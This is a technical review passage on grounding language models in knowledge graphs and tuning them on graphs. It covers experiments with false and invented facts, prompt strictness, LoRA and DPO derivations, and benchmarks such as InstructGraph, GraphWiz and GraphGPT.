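*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice medical exam questions, with and without facts from PrimeKG, a public biomedical graph. Without those facts, the models could still use what they had learned in training. Adding the facts changed no model's score by more than 3.4 points. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% alone and 92.0% when another model queried the graph for it.

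They then built a graph of invented drugs and diseases. The models' scores rose from between 21% and 23%, about chance level, without the graph to between 98.7% and 100% with it. A third test put familiar and invented facts in the same graph. The models already had perfect scores on the familiar facts, so the graph could not improve them, but accuracy on the invented facts rose from between 22% and 33% to 100%.

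The results with invented facts are convincing evidence that a graph is most useful for things the model doesn't know. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the exam result to the models having already learned PrimeKG's facts. Another possible explanation is that the graph queries often didn't return what the question needed, even though 82% of them returned something.

Models can sometimes answer questions about new facts without the graph, too. Without it, the models chose the right drug for a condition about 84% of the time on 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru think the drug names revealed many of the answers, since a name ending in "-penem", for example, points to an antibiotic. Anyone who uses recent facts to rule out answers from memory therefore still needs to test the model without the graph.

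### The cost of a strict prompt

A strict prompt clearly prevents models from answering from memory when no facts are supplied. Canedo couldn't determine how it affects F1 when the supplied facts are correct. The strict prompt required a line starting with "Answer:", which the scoring program could easily find. The permissive prompt didn't, so the models often replied in ordinary prose and the program had to use a backup method to extract the answer. The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 with the backup method on and to raise it by 0.039 with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, even though the models' responses were the same.

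Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, get closer to an answer, because their strict and permissive prompts ask for the same answer format. Their benchmark, GRACE, takes LC-QuAD 2.0 questions and gives each one four versions of its subgraph. They tested two open-weight models without training them, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero:

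| Subgraph | Qwen: strict / permissive | Llama: strict / permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 / 70.5 | 53.3 / 55.7 |
| One triple of the answer path removed | 35.0 / 37.3 | 23.3 / 31.7 |
| Answer path leads to a wrong answer | −66.7 / −63.9 | −18.5 / −19.1 |
| True and false paths together | 42.7 / 46.5 | 38.7 / 41.8 |

Given the original subgraph, Llama scored 2.4 points lower with the strict prompt than with the permissive one, and Qwen's score did not drop. The permissive prompt is also much longer and was written for multiple-choice questions, so the wording could explain a gap this small. Still, this is fairly good evidence that, for these two models, a strict prompt lowers scores only slightly when the right facts are supplied.

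The second row also fills a gap in Canedo's experiments, which supplied either the whole answer path or none of it. Removing a single triple roughly halved most of the scores. Allowing the models to use memory raised Llama's score by 8.4 points here but Qwen's by only 2.3. Even on questions they had answered correctly with no graph, the models got only 66% to 68% right under the permissive prompt with a triple missing, and they mostly declined to answer the rest.

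### When the graph contradicts the model

Memory helped even less when the supplied facts were false. On questions the models could answer unaided, Qwen was correct only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0% when the permissive prompt included a false path. Qwen usually gave a wrong answer (72.4%), while Llama usually declined to answer (68.2%). An unrelated subgraph did much less harm in Canedo's test, where the models still had an F1 of 0.551 on questions they could answer alone. The two tests used different models and scores, but it makes sense that an irrelevant graph would interfere less with memory than one that supplies a wrong answer.

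Implausible false facts still misled Qwen. The program that generated the false facts inserted George Washington by default, making him the wrong answer in 101 of the 675 false subgraphs. One listed him as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Qwen scored −73.3 on the George Washington questions and −61.7 on the others. *Task Matters* found that models rely more on memory as a passage becomes less plausible, but Qwen showed no sign of that here.

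Commercial models can be just as likely to follow the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). Each sentence carried the same information as a triple, and the prompt didn't say whether to trust it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

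The models resisted the false sentence more if they had already given an answer. When it was presented as a new source contradicting the model's own earlier reply, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models in the study, including two with open weights, were more likely to resist on well-known subjects. Instructions had a larger effect. The models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Directly telling a model to rely on memory seems to work better than the prompts in the other experiments, which left the choice open.

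Whether this compliance is a problem depends on how often the graph is wrong. Pham and Tran show that the average score of any fixed way of handling the facts is a straight line:

S(π) = π × S(right) + (1 − π) × S(wrong)

Here π is the share of subgraphs that give the right answer, among those that give any answer. With the permissive prompt, Qwen's score is 70.5π − 63.9(1 − π), which reaches zero when π is about 0.48. Llama's reaches zero at about 0.26. Both models score roughly zero with no graph, because they are wrong about as often as they are right. Qwen would therefore do better without a graph on these questions only if the graph were wrong more than half the time.

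Pham and Tran also tried to make better use of the models' memory without retraining them. Their system has the model write what it knows as separate notes. Small trained classifiers then judge the notes and choose an answer. On questions the models could answer unaided, this raised accuracy when the supplied path was false to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama. At the default setting, which assumes that only a quarter of the subgraphs are right, Qwen's score with the original subgraph fell from 70.5 to 64.3. A developer with a reliable graph can raise that assumed share.

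### False facts along a longer chain

Following one false sentence is easy compared with combining several false facts. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, tested this with questions that run through a table, a text passage and a knowledge graph. They changed one entity in each, then told the models to use only these sources. The sources averaged about 8,200 tokens per question. The models also had to write out their reasoning, which the researchers compared with a reference chain. These are some of the results, in per cent, averaged over the six possible orders of the three sources:

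| Model | Correct answer | Correct reasoning chain |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.0 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2 | 65.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 52.5 |

In one example, the altered graph lists the American pole vaulter Bill Graber as competing for Saint Lucia. GPT-5 wrote that the graph gave his country as the United States, attributing a fact from memory to the graph. It then gave "Bill Graber" as the final answer to a question about a country.

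DeepSeek-V4-Flash also answered "Saint Lucia" to this question, but Chu and colleagues marked its chain as wrong. Its first step named an athlete from the table, while the reference chain named the pole vault event. The model mentioned the event in its next step. Many readers would accept that reasoning, so the chain scores probably make some models look worse than they are.

The order of the sources mattered for some models. GPT-4.1 mini's answer accuracy ranged from 69.2% to 75.0%, while GPT-5's varied by less than 2.5 points. Canedo found that order had no effect, but that experiment shuffled triples within a single subgraph. This one reordered whole documents, so the two results don't conflict.

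Chu and colleagues did not ask the same questions with the original, true facts, so GPT-5's wrong answers could come from a tendency to reject false facts or from difficulty following a chain through a table, a passage and a graph.

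## Instruction tuning on graphs written as text

Instruction tuning changes the model itself, f in the formula A = f(g(G), q(Q)), instead of its input.

### What one training example contains

Here is a training example built from the four triples about Titanic:

| Part | Content | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the question from the graph. | No |
| Graph | The four triples in a text encoding | No |
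| Question | In which country was the director of Titanic born? | No |
| Answer | Canada | Yes |

The model receives the instruction, the graph and the question, and assigns a probability to each token of the answer. If X is all the text before the answer and y₁, …, yₙ are the answer's tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's weights. Suppose "Canada" is one token, followed by a token that ends the response, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90. The loss is −ln 0.60 − ln 0.90, or about 0.62. Training adjusts the weights to make these tokens more likely, and at probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 the loss would be 0.12. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens because the aim is to teach the model to answer questions, not to write them.

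The loss is the same whether the model found "Canada" in the graph or recalled it. A model that can already recall where Cameron was born starts with a low loss and learns little from this example about reading graphs. *Investigating Instruction Tuning Large Language Models on Graphs* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by replacing node names with labels such as "product11". The answer to the Titanic question would then be something like "country1", which no model can recall from its training data.

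### Updating a small part of the model

LoRA saves memory by leaving the original weights frozen. To a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, it adds a trainable term:

W + (α / r) × B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. B starts out as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. In Llama 2 7B, a typical attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, A and B together have 262,144, which is 1.6% as many.

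*InstructGraph* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used that rank with α set to 128, which multiplies LoRA's update by four. In a comparison on a tenth of the training data, LoRA did better than two other parameter-efficient methods and about as well as updating every weight.

### A tuned 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4

InstructGraph starts from Llama 2 7B and writes every graph in a format that resembles program code. The running example would look like this:

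```
Graph[name="wiki-knowledge-graph"] {
entity_list = ["Titanic", "James Cameron", "Ontario", "Canada", "1954"];
triple_list = [("Titanic" -> "James Cameron")[relation="director"],
("James Cameron" -> "Ontario")[relation="born in"],
("Ontario" -> "Canada")[relation="located in"],
("James Cameron" -> "1954")[relation="birth year"]];
}
```

The model also uses this format when a task requires it to produce a graph, and a program can then read the result.

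The training tasks fall into three groups. Structure tasks include finding cycles and shortest paths and counting a node's links. Language tasks include describing a graph in prose, answering questions about it, classifying nodes and predicting the relation between two entities. In generation tasks, the model turns a passage or a description into a graph. In a fourth group, used only for testing, the model builds its own graph as a step towards solving an arithmetic or logic problem.

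The paper's main text gives totals of about 1.6 million tuning examples and 100,000 preference examples, but its breakdown by task adds up to 1.34 million and 85,820. Of the tuning examples, 53% are captions, 29% involve extracting facts from text, and only 4.5% are questions to answer from a graph.

On 29 test tasks, the tuned model averaged 79.84%, which was 13.08 points above GPT-4 at the time. These are the averages for each type of task, calculated from the paper's scores:

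| Type of task (number of tasks) | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | InstructGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph structure (6) | 20.7 | 59.5 | 69.6 |
| Captions (5) | 76.6 | 88.4 | 93.1 |
| Question answering (4) | 32.1 | 62.8 | 72.2 |
| Node classification (5) | 61.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| Relation prediction (3) | 6.4 | 56.0 | 85.1 |
| Information extraction (3) | 26.7 | 31.7 | 66.5 |
| Relevance, recommendation and graph generation (3) | 39.1 | 82.6 | 90.0 |

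The overall average mixes accuracy, F1 and BLEU (a measure of how closely a text's wording matches a reference), so the 13-point lead has no precise meaning. Half of the lead comes from six tasks on relation prediction and information extraction. Correct outputs for these tasks must use the dataset's own names for relations, and InstructGraph's training data included those names in tens of thousands of examples.

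The paper calls its tests "zero-shot" because the prompts contained no worked examples, but InstructGraph had trained on the same 29 tasks, whereas GPT-4 had only the instructions. The results show how much a small model can gain from training on a task, but not that it is better with graphs in general. Even with this training, InstructGraph trailed GPT-4 on five tasks, including questions about Wikipedia tables rewritten as graphs (47.82% against 60.78%), though it led on WebQSP (73.30% against 61.57%).

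The tuning doesn't seem to have damaged the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, its score rose from 45.65% to 51.62%.

### Teaching a model to object to a damaged graph

Instruction tuning trains a model only on good responses. Preference training uses a good and a bad response to the same prompt and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one.

To create such pairs, Wang and colleagues replaced, added or removed facts in the training graphs. The paper's main text gives the preferred response to a damaged graph as a refusal, an apology explaining that the graph contains wrong information and that the question is therefore unanswerable. An appendix shows that the responses varied more than this. Applied to the Titanic question, its templates would give these pairs:

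| Change to the graph | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Canada" | An answer taken from another example |
| Cameron's birthplace becomes Queensland | Names the false triple, then gives "Canada" | "Canada" |
| A second, contradictory birthplace appears | Lists the contradictory triples and declines to answer | "Canada" |
| (Ontario, located in, Canada) is missing | Gives "Canada" from world knowledge and notes that the graph lacks it | "Canada" |

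For tasks about a graph's structure, such as finding the shortest path, the preferred response to any of this damage is a refusal.

The responses to the false birthplace and the missing triple are close to ideal. But the rejected response is never "Australia", the answer that the edited graph supports, so the pairs discourage the model from silently answering from memory but don't directly discourage it from following a false fact.

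The model can also recognise a false birthplace only if it has learned the true one. It would not have learned the facts in a company's private graph, and the training might have taught it to discount facts merely because they are new to it, which would make it depend less on the context.

### The DPO loss

InstructGraph's preference training uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Its derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of choices, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

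P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the reward. Training should increase the reward without moving the model far from a reference model, which is usually the instruction-tuned model it started as. The goal is therefore to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and KL measures how far apart their probabilities are. A larger β keeps them closer together. The solution to this problem is

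π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss:

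L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The reward has disappeared, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate model to estimate it.

Suppose β is 0.1, the log-ratio for the preferred response is +2 and the log-ratio for the rejected one is −1. The preferred response is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −ln 0.574, or about 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

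The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give a loss of 0.55, even though the preferred response would have become less likely. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the preferred response when it writes freely.

### Fewer hallucinations, or more refusals

To measure hallucination, Wang and colleagues gave the models pairs of responses like those in training. A model passed if it assigned the correct response a lower perplexity, which means that it found the text more likely, token for token. These are the pass rates in per cent:

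| Model | Structure | Captions | Question answering | Node classification | Information extraction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.64 | 57.96 | 70.70 | 74.68 | 37.40 | 55.88 |
| After instruction tuning | 50.32 | 81.15 | 77.85 | 83.16 | 69.14 | 72.32 |
| After preference training | 57.80 | 87.44 | 84.44 | 88.98 | 91.44 | 82.02 |

Preference training added 9.7 points on average. Examples with missing facts contributed the most to question answering. Leaving them out of training lowered the score from 84.44% to 79.35%, compared with 82.10% when examples with false facts were left out and 83.70% when those with contradictory facts were.

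Random picking would score 50%, so even the final score on structure tasks is not much better than chance. The models also didn't have to write anything. The correct responses to damaged graphs follow the same templates as in training, so some of the improvement could come from learning to favour those stock phrases.

The test can't detect needless refusals because, when the graph is intact, the only options are the right answer and an answer from another example. A model that refused every question in real use could still get a perfect score. The training pairs have the same gap, since none of them teaches the model to prefer a right answer to a refusal when the graph is intact. InstructGraph's 79.84% doesn't help measure needless refusals either, because it comes from the version before preference training and the paper gives no equivalent score for the version after it.

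It is therefore still unclear whether this training causes needless refusals, although its design gives some reason to expect them. A direct test would let the model answer freely from intact graphs and count its refusals before and after preference training. The graphs should include invented facts, because a model is most likely to mistake unfamiliar facts for errors. If refusals did increase, developers could add training pairs that rank the right answer above a refusal.

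### Training on worked solutions

The answer in a training example can include the reasoning that leads to it. Chen, Tang and Li (2024), in *GraphWiz*, trained models this way on nine types of problem about random graphs. Nobody had written out enough solutions to learn from, so they used other models to produce them:

1. A program generated 27,000 problems and calculated the answers.
2. GPT-4 tried each problem three times. Keeping only the attempts with the right answer left fewer than 8,000 samples.
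3. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B on those samples and had it generate 30 more solutions per problem.
4. They again kept solutions with the right answer and selected a varied set. This produced 72,785 solutions to 17,158 problems.

The filter checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty steps can pass if its answer happens to be correct. This is most likely on the five problem types with yes-or-no answers.

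A DPO stage followed. The model tried 9,000 new problems 20 times each. The preferred response was its longest correct solution, and the rejected one was a wrong solution that closely resembled it. This gave 6,166 pairs. These are the accuracies in per cent, with two worked examples in GPT-4's prompt:

| Task | GPT-4 | GraphWiz, Llama 2 7B | With DPO | GraphWiz, Mistral 7B | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
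| Is there a cycle? | 52.50 | 91.50 | 89.00 | 92.00 | 85.50 |
| Are two nodes connected? | 62.75 | 87.00 | 82.50 | 89.50 | 79.50 |
| Is the graph bipartite? | 74.25 | 74.00 | 84.75 | 72.00 | 85.50 |
| Topological sort | 25.25 | 18.00 | 46.75 | 19.00 | 85.25 |
| Shortest path | 18.25 | 28.00 | 24.00 | 31.25 | 12.50 |
| Maximum triangle sum | 31.00 | 38.25 | 52.75 | 38.75 | 29.00 |
| Maximum flow | 7.75 | 24.50 | 43.50 | 29.25 | 35.50 |
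| Is there a Hamilton path? | 75.75 | 52.25 | 81.50 | 26.50 | 62.75 |
| Does a subgraph match? | 46.75 | 82.25 | 77.25 | 85.50 | 48.50 |
| Reported average | 43.81 | 55.08 | 65.00 | 53.75 | 58.22 |

DPO raised average accuracy for both models but lowered accuracy on four tasks for Llama 2 and five for Mistral. Mistral's overall gain came entirely from topological sort, which means ordering nodes so that every link points forward. Across the other eight tasks, Mistral's average fell from 58.1% to 54.8%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can hurt performance on specific tasks.

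The high scores on some yes-or-no tasks are also less impressive than they look. When trained on bare answers, without any reasoning, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B all scored exactly 73.75% at detecting cycles, most likely because they gave the same answer every time. On connectivity, Llama 2 7B scored 83.50% after training on bare answers, so the worked solutions added only 3.5 points.

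Graph size also limited accuracy. GPT-4 and GraphWiz mostly listed possible routes one by one to find the shortest path, and their accuracy was close to zero on graphs of more than 60 nodes.

In *Retrieval and Reasoning on KGs*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2024) used worked solutions to train a model on knowledge graphs and measured their effect. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat in three stages. The model first did more than 800,000 short exercises on graphs written in YAML, such as predicting a missing entity or relation. It then trained on the text of the Freebase graph, and finally on worked solutions to WebQSP and CWQ questions. These solutions were based on facts from an untrained retriever, so that the model would get used to irrelevant and missing triples.

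The full system had a Hits@1 of 91.5 on WebQSP and 68.7 on CWQ, although the paper's definition makes this the looser Hit score. Leaving out one stage at a time had these effects on CWQ:

| Training | Hits@1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 68.7 | 55.6 |
| Without the exercises | 68.0 | 55.1 |
| Without the Freebase text | 69.4 | 54.1 |
| Without the worked solutions | 42.6 | 32.3 |

Almost all of the benefit came from practice at answering questions from a graph, rather than from familiarity with the format. Little of InstructGraph's huge training set was question answering, so its size overstates how much of this practice it provides.

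However, the worked solutions are limited as evidence of faithful reasoning. Llama 2 70B wrote them with the correct answer in its prompt, so the smaller model learned to imitate justifications of a known answer, not the process of finding one. Ji and colleagues measured only whether the answers were correct, not whether the reasoning used the supplied facts.

### The choice of encoding after training

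A developer who trains a model can pick any encoding and teach the model to read it. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to tune Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 billion parameters, on graphs written as prose, JSON or DOT, a language for drawing graphs. Their benchmark divides 14 tasks into 79 sub-tasks. The task of listing neighbours, for example, includes finding a product's brand and finding other products that customers viewed. Half the graphs came from Amazon's product catalogue and half from a network of academic papers. The benchmark has 44,240 training examples and 18,960 test examples.

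They conclude that JSON was consistently the best format. The average scores on the academic network don't support this very strongly:

| Tuned model | Prose | JSON | DOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 66.74 | 68.30 | 65.86 |
| Mistral | 75.69 | 75.64 | 74.03 |
| Gemma | 75.20 | 75.50 | 75.29 |

Only Llama 2 did clearly better with JSON, and Mistral did slightly better with prose. JSON also used about 12% more tokens than prose on this network. Tuning mattered far more than format. The standard chat version of Gemma scored between 23.5 and 27.3 on the same tests, about 50 points below the tuned version.

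For knowledge graphs, saving space may be a better reason to choose a format. Ji and colleagues found that writing the supplied facts in YAML made them 25% to 28% shorter than writing them as separate triples.

### Comparison with models built for graphs

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs*, compared two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 16 specialised graph models. They tuned the language models with LoRA in a single pass through the training data. The main tasks were to classify the nodes of four networks, such as papers by subject or products by category, and to predict whether two nodes were linked.

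Tuning raised the 8B model's average accuracy at classifying nodes from 68.5% to 86.4%. The best specialised model, LLaGA, which also contains a language model, scored 85.9%, and a standard graph neural network scored 82.1%. At predicting links, the 3B model scored 97.1% after tuning on nine styles of prompt and 96.1% after tuning on two, while the best specialised model scored 96.3%.

Tuned language models had a larger advantage when training data was scarce. With five examples per category, the 8B model averaged 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for the best specialised model and 50.7% for the standard network.

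These models could have seen the test data in training, since the papers and product descriptions are public. To check, the researchers tuned Llama 2 13B, whose original training data ended in September 2022, and tested it on computer science papers from 2023. It classified 75.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.5% on the older benchmark, so memorised papers can't explain much of its success.

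It is less clear how much the models relied on the links. The tuned 8B model averaged 77.3% when given only the target node's own text, and 86.4% when also given the text of neighbours up to two hops away. The neighbours' text helped, but perhaps only by supplying extra keywords, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

The benchmark also includes algorithmic problems on random graphs of 10 to 20 nodes. The tuned 8B model found the shortest path 57.0% of the time, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o and 39.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did better on maximum flow (16.4% against 13.5%). As Wang and colleagues point out, classical algorithms solve these problems more reliably than any language model, so the scores are mainly useful for testing whether tuning teaches reasoning.

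### Graph reasoning or patterns in the training data

A tuned model usually faces test questions that closely resemble its training questions. A high score can then come from learning the wording, the size of the graphs or the usual form of the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, tested this by training models on one kind of problem and testing them on another. They used Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, which they tuned through OpenAI's API, and measured the share of the possible gain that carried over:

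gap recovered = (accuracy after training on other data − untuned accuracy) / (accuracy after training on matching data − untuned accuracy)

In one test, the models learned to tell whether two numbered nodes were connected, then answered the same kind of question about people and their friendships. Llama 2 scored 51.8%, compared with 51.6% untuned and 69.4% when trained on friendships, so it achieved about 1% of the gain that training on friendships would have given it. GPT-3.5 achieved 42%. When the nodes stayed numbered and only the edge format changed, from an edge list to an incident list, Llama 2 achieved 67%. Developers can train on almost any encoding, but switching to a different one afterwards can remove nearly all the benefit.

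Training helped less as the test moved further from the training data. Training on one wording significantly improved results on another in 33 of 48 combinations of model, task and wording, but recovered at least 80% of the gap in only 10. When the task changed, training helped significantly in 8 of 24 cases and never recovered 80% of the gap. Training on connectivity even lowered Llama 2's accuracy at topological sort, from 14.8% to 3.8%.

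The last test used everyday questions, such as multi-hop questions about general knowledge and questions about the order of steps in a task. Training on artificial graph problems significantly improved scores in 6% of settings and lowered them in 69%. The questions didn't include a graph, so they don't measure how well a model reads one, but the results suggest that training on random graphs is a poor way to teach multi-hop reasoning in general.

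Zhang and colleagues describe DPO as the most promising remedy. It scored best on two of the four everyday datasets and recovered the highest share of the gap on artificial problems. But average accuracy on the shortest-path tests dropped from 48.9% with ordinary tuning to 4.7% with DPO. The high share recovered means very little when it is a ratio of two such small numbers.

Zhu and colleagues found better generalisation after training on dozens of sub-tasks at once. They tested it at three levels.

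On new sub-tasks, the models did nearly as well as on familiar ones when the answer was a node, a pair of nodes, a subgraph or a yes or no, but much worse when they had to count, trace a path or predict a link. After Llama 2 was trained on the academic network, 77% of its paths for new sub-tasks began at the wrong node, and 71% of those began at a paper, as the training paths had. A model trained on paths that start from films could fail in the same way when a question starts from a director.

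Moving to a new domain reduced performance only slightly for Mistral and Gemma, but more for Llama 2. When trained on Amazon products and tested on academic papers, Llama 2 did 6.4% worse than when trained on papers, Mistral did 1.4% worse and Gemma did 0.5% better. When trained on papers and tested on products, the three models did 10.6%, 3.7% and 4.5% worse, respectively, than when trained on products. These averages exclude link prediction, where training had already failed to carry over to new sub-tasks.

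With new types of answer, the researchers left three types out of Mistral's training altogether. The last column below applies Zhang and colleagues' formula to the results:

| Network and type of answer | Untuned | Tuned without this type | Tuned with it | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, pairs of nodes | 8.38 | 56.43 | 81.18 | 66% |
| Amazon, yes or no | 37.30 | 90.18 | 98.73 | 86% |
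| Amazon, subgraphs | 8.86 | 53.65 | 83.32 | 60% |
| Academic, pairs of nodes | 10.81 | 40.90 | 79.58 | 44% |
| Academic, yes or no | 41.09 | 77.15 | 99.16 | 62% |
| Academic, subgraphs | 7.74 | 36.64 | 84.13 | 38% |

This is real transfer, though only one result exceeds 80%. Part of the improvement could come from learning to answer in a usable format. The untuned model scored below 50% on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, and any graph training might have fixed that.

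Transfer between domains can work for knowledge graph questions too. Ji and colleagues tested their model on three-hop questions about films from MetaQA, a benchmark it had not trained on. The model scored 58.6 on Hits@1, compared with 33.6 for the original Llama 2, and reached 76.0 after further training on the new graph and questions.

The more recent *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses much harder problems. It has 202 tasks, many of which combine several graph problems, on graphs of 10 to 10,000 nodes. GraphWiz did better than its base model on classical problems like those in its training data, but not on problems adapted from programming tests. On combined problems, it did better only on graphs of 10 nodes. GCoder, a model trained to solve graph problems by writing code, did worse than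 its untuned base model at every graph size.

More varied instructions don't necessarily solve the problem. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that receive graphs as learned vectors, found that training on varied instructions helped with the variations it covered but hardly at all with others.

A tuned model may still learn a new task from only a few examples. The graph-tuned models in *Less is More* (2025) struggled with unfamiliar graph tasks at first but learned them quickly from 30 examples, generally faster than models without earlier graph training. But with P-tuning, which trains vectors added to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, the models with earlier graph training scored slightly lower than those without it on all four new tasks.

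## Feeding a graph to a model as learned vectors

A developer can give a model a graph as learned vectors, called graph tokens, instead of training it to read the graph as text. This can make the input much shorter. The developer needs the model's weights both to use the vectors and to train the parts that produce them, because training has to pass error signals back through the language model to those parts.

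### From node names to graph tokens

Most systems build graph tokens in roughly the same way. The dimensions below come from *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which uses Llama 2 7B to reproduce G-Retriever, a 2024 system for answering questions about graphs.

1. Encode the text. A text encoder turns each node's name or description into a vector of 1,024 numbers. For N nodes, these form a matrix H₀ with N rows and 1,024 columns.
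2. Mix in the neighbours. A graph neural network updates the matrix over several rounds. In a simple version, each round computes Hₗ = f(A × Hₗ₋₁ × Wₗ). Here A has N rows and N columns and averages each node with its neighbours, Wₗ is a trainable matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, and f is a non-linear function. G-Retriever uses four rounds of a more elaborate version, which weights neighbours unequally and also takes in the relations.
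3. Pool the nodes. Averaging the rows gives one vector h of 1,024 numbers for the whole subgraph. Systems that use one token per node skip this step.
4. Project the result. A small network called a projector converts h to the length of the model's word vectors:

t = W₂ × σ(W₁ × h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ has 2,048 rows and 1,024 columns, and W₂ has 4,096 rows and 2,048 columns. The graph token t therefore has 4,096 numbers, like every word vector in Llama 2 7B. The function σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss, applied to each number separately. G-Retriever places t and a text version of the same subgraph before the question.

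Training uses the instruction-tuning loss, with the graph tokens added to the prompt. It can adjust the weights of the graph encoder, the projector and the language model, as Chen, Wang and colleagues describe in *A Unified Graph Language Model for Multi-Domain Multi-Task Graph Alignment Instruction Tuning* (2026). A developer can also freeze some of these components.

### One round of neighbour averaging

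Suppose each node's vector has only two numbers, the first high for things to do with film and the second high for places. Leaving out W and f, one round replaces each vector in the Titanic example with the average of itself and its neighbours:

| Node | Before | Averaged with | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | (4, 0) | James Cameron | (3, 0) |
| James Cameron | (2, 0) | Titanic, Ontario, 1954 | (1.5, 1) |
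| Ontario | (0, 4) | James Cameron, Canada | (0.67, 3.33) |
| Canada | (0, 6) | Ontario | (0, 5) |
| 1954 | (0, 0) | James Cameron | (1, 0) |

Cameron's vector now contains some information about places because Ontario is his neighbour, but Titanic's doesn't yet. A second round changes Titanic's vector to (2.25, 0.5), where the 0.5 comes from Ontario through Cameron.

Pooling the five vectors after one round gives (1.23, 1.87). This pair indicates a mixture of films and places, but not where Cameron was born. If Queensland's starting vector were also (0, 4), replacing Ontario with Queensland would give the same pooled vector. Real vectors can encode finer distinctions, but a single vector still has to encode every fact in the subgraph.

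### GraphGPT's two tuning stages

*GraphGPT* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early system, classified research papers in citation networks using the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna and one graph token per paper. The graph encoder was first trained to give each paper a vector close to the vector for its text.

In the first tuning stage, the model received the graph tokens for a group of linked papers and a shuffled list of their titles, and had to put the titles in the same order as the tokens. This stage needed no human labels because the correct order was already known. In the second stage, the model received graph tokens and a paper's title and abstract, and had to name the paper's subject. The language model and the graph encoder stayed frozen in both stages.

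These are the accuracies, in per cent, after training on computer science papers:

| Version | Computer science papers | PubMed (3 classes) | Cora (70 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Vicuna, text only | 49.6 | 63.5 | 14.9 |
| Second stage only | 75.1 | 64.8 | 8.1 |
| Both stages | 62.6 | 70.1 | 12.6 |
| Both stages, with reasoning written by GPT-3.5 | 57.6 | 52.1 | 18.1 |

The title-matching stage improved results on the two unfamiliar networks but lowered the score on the familiar one by 12.5 points. On Cora, the standard two-stage model did worse than Vicuna with no graph and no tuning. Adding GPT-3.5's reasoning fixed this but lowered the PubMed score below untuned Vicuna's. This trade-off doesn't show in the paper's ablation, which takes the PubMed figure from one version and the Cora figure from the other. The ablation's "no structure" condition is also untuned Vicuna, so the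 comparison can't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of training.

### LightPROF: one token for each path

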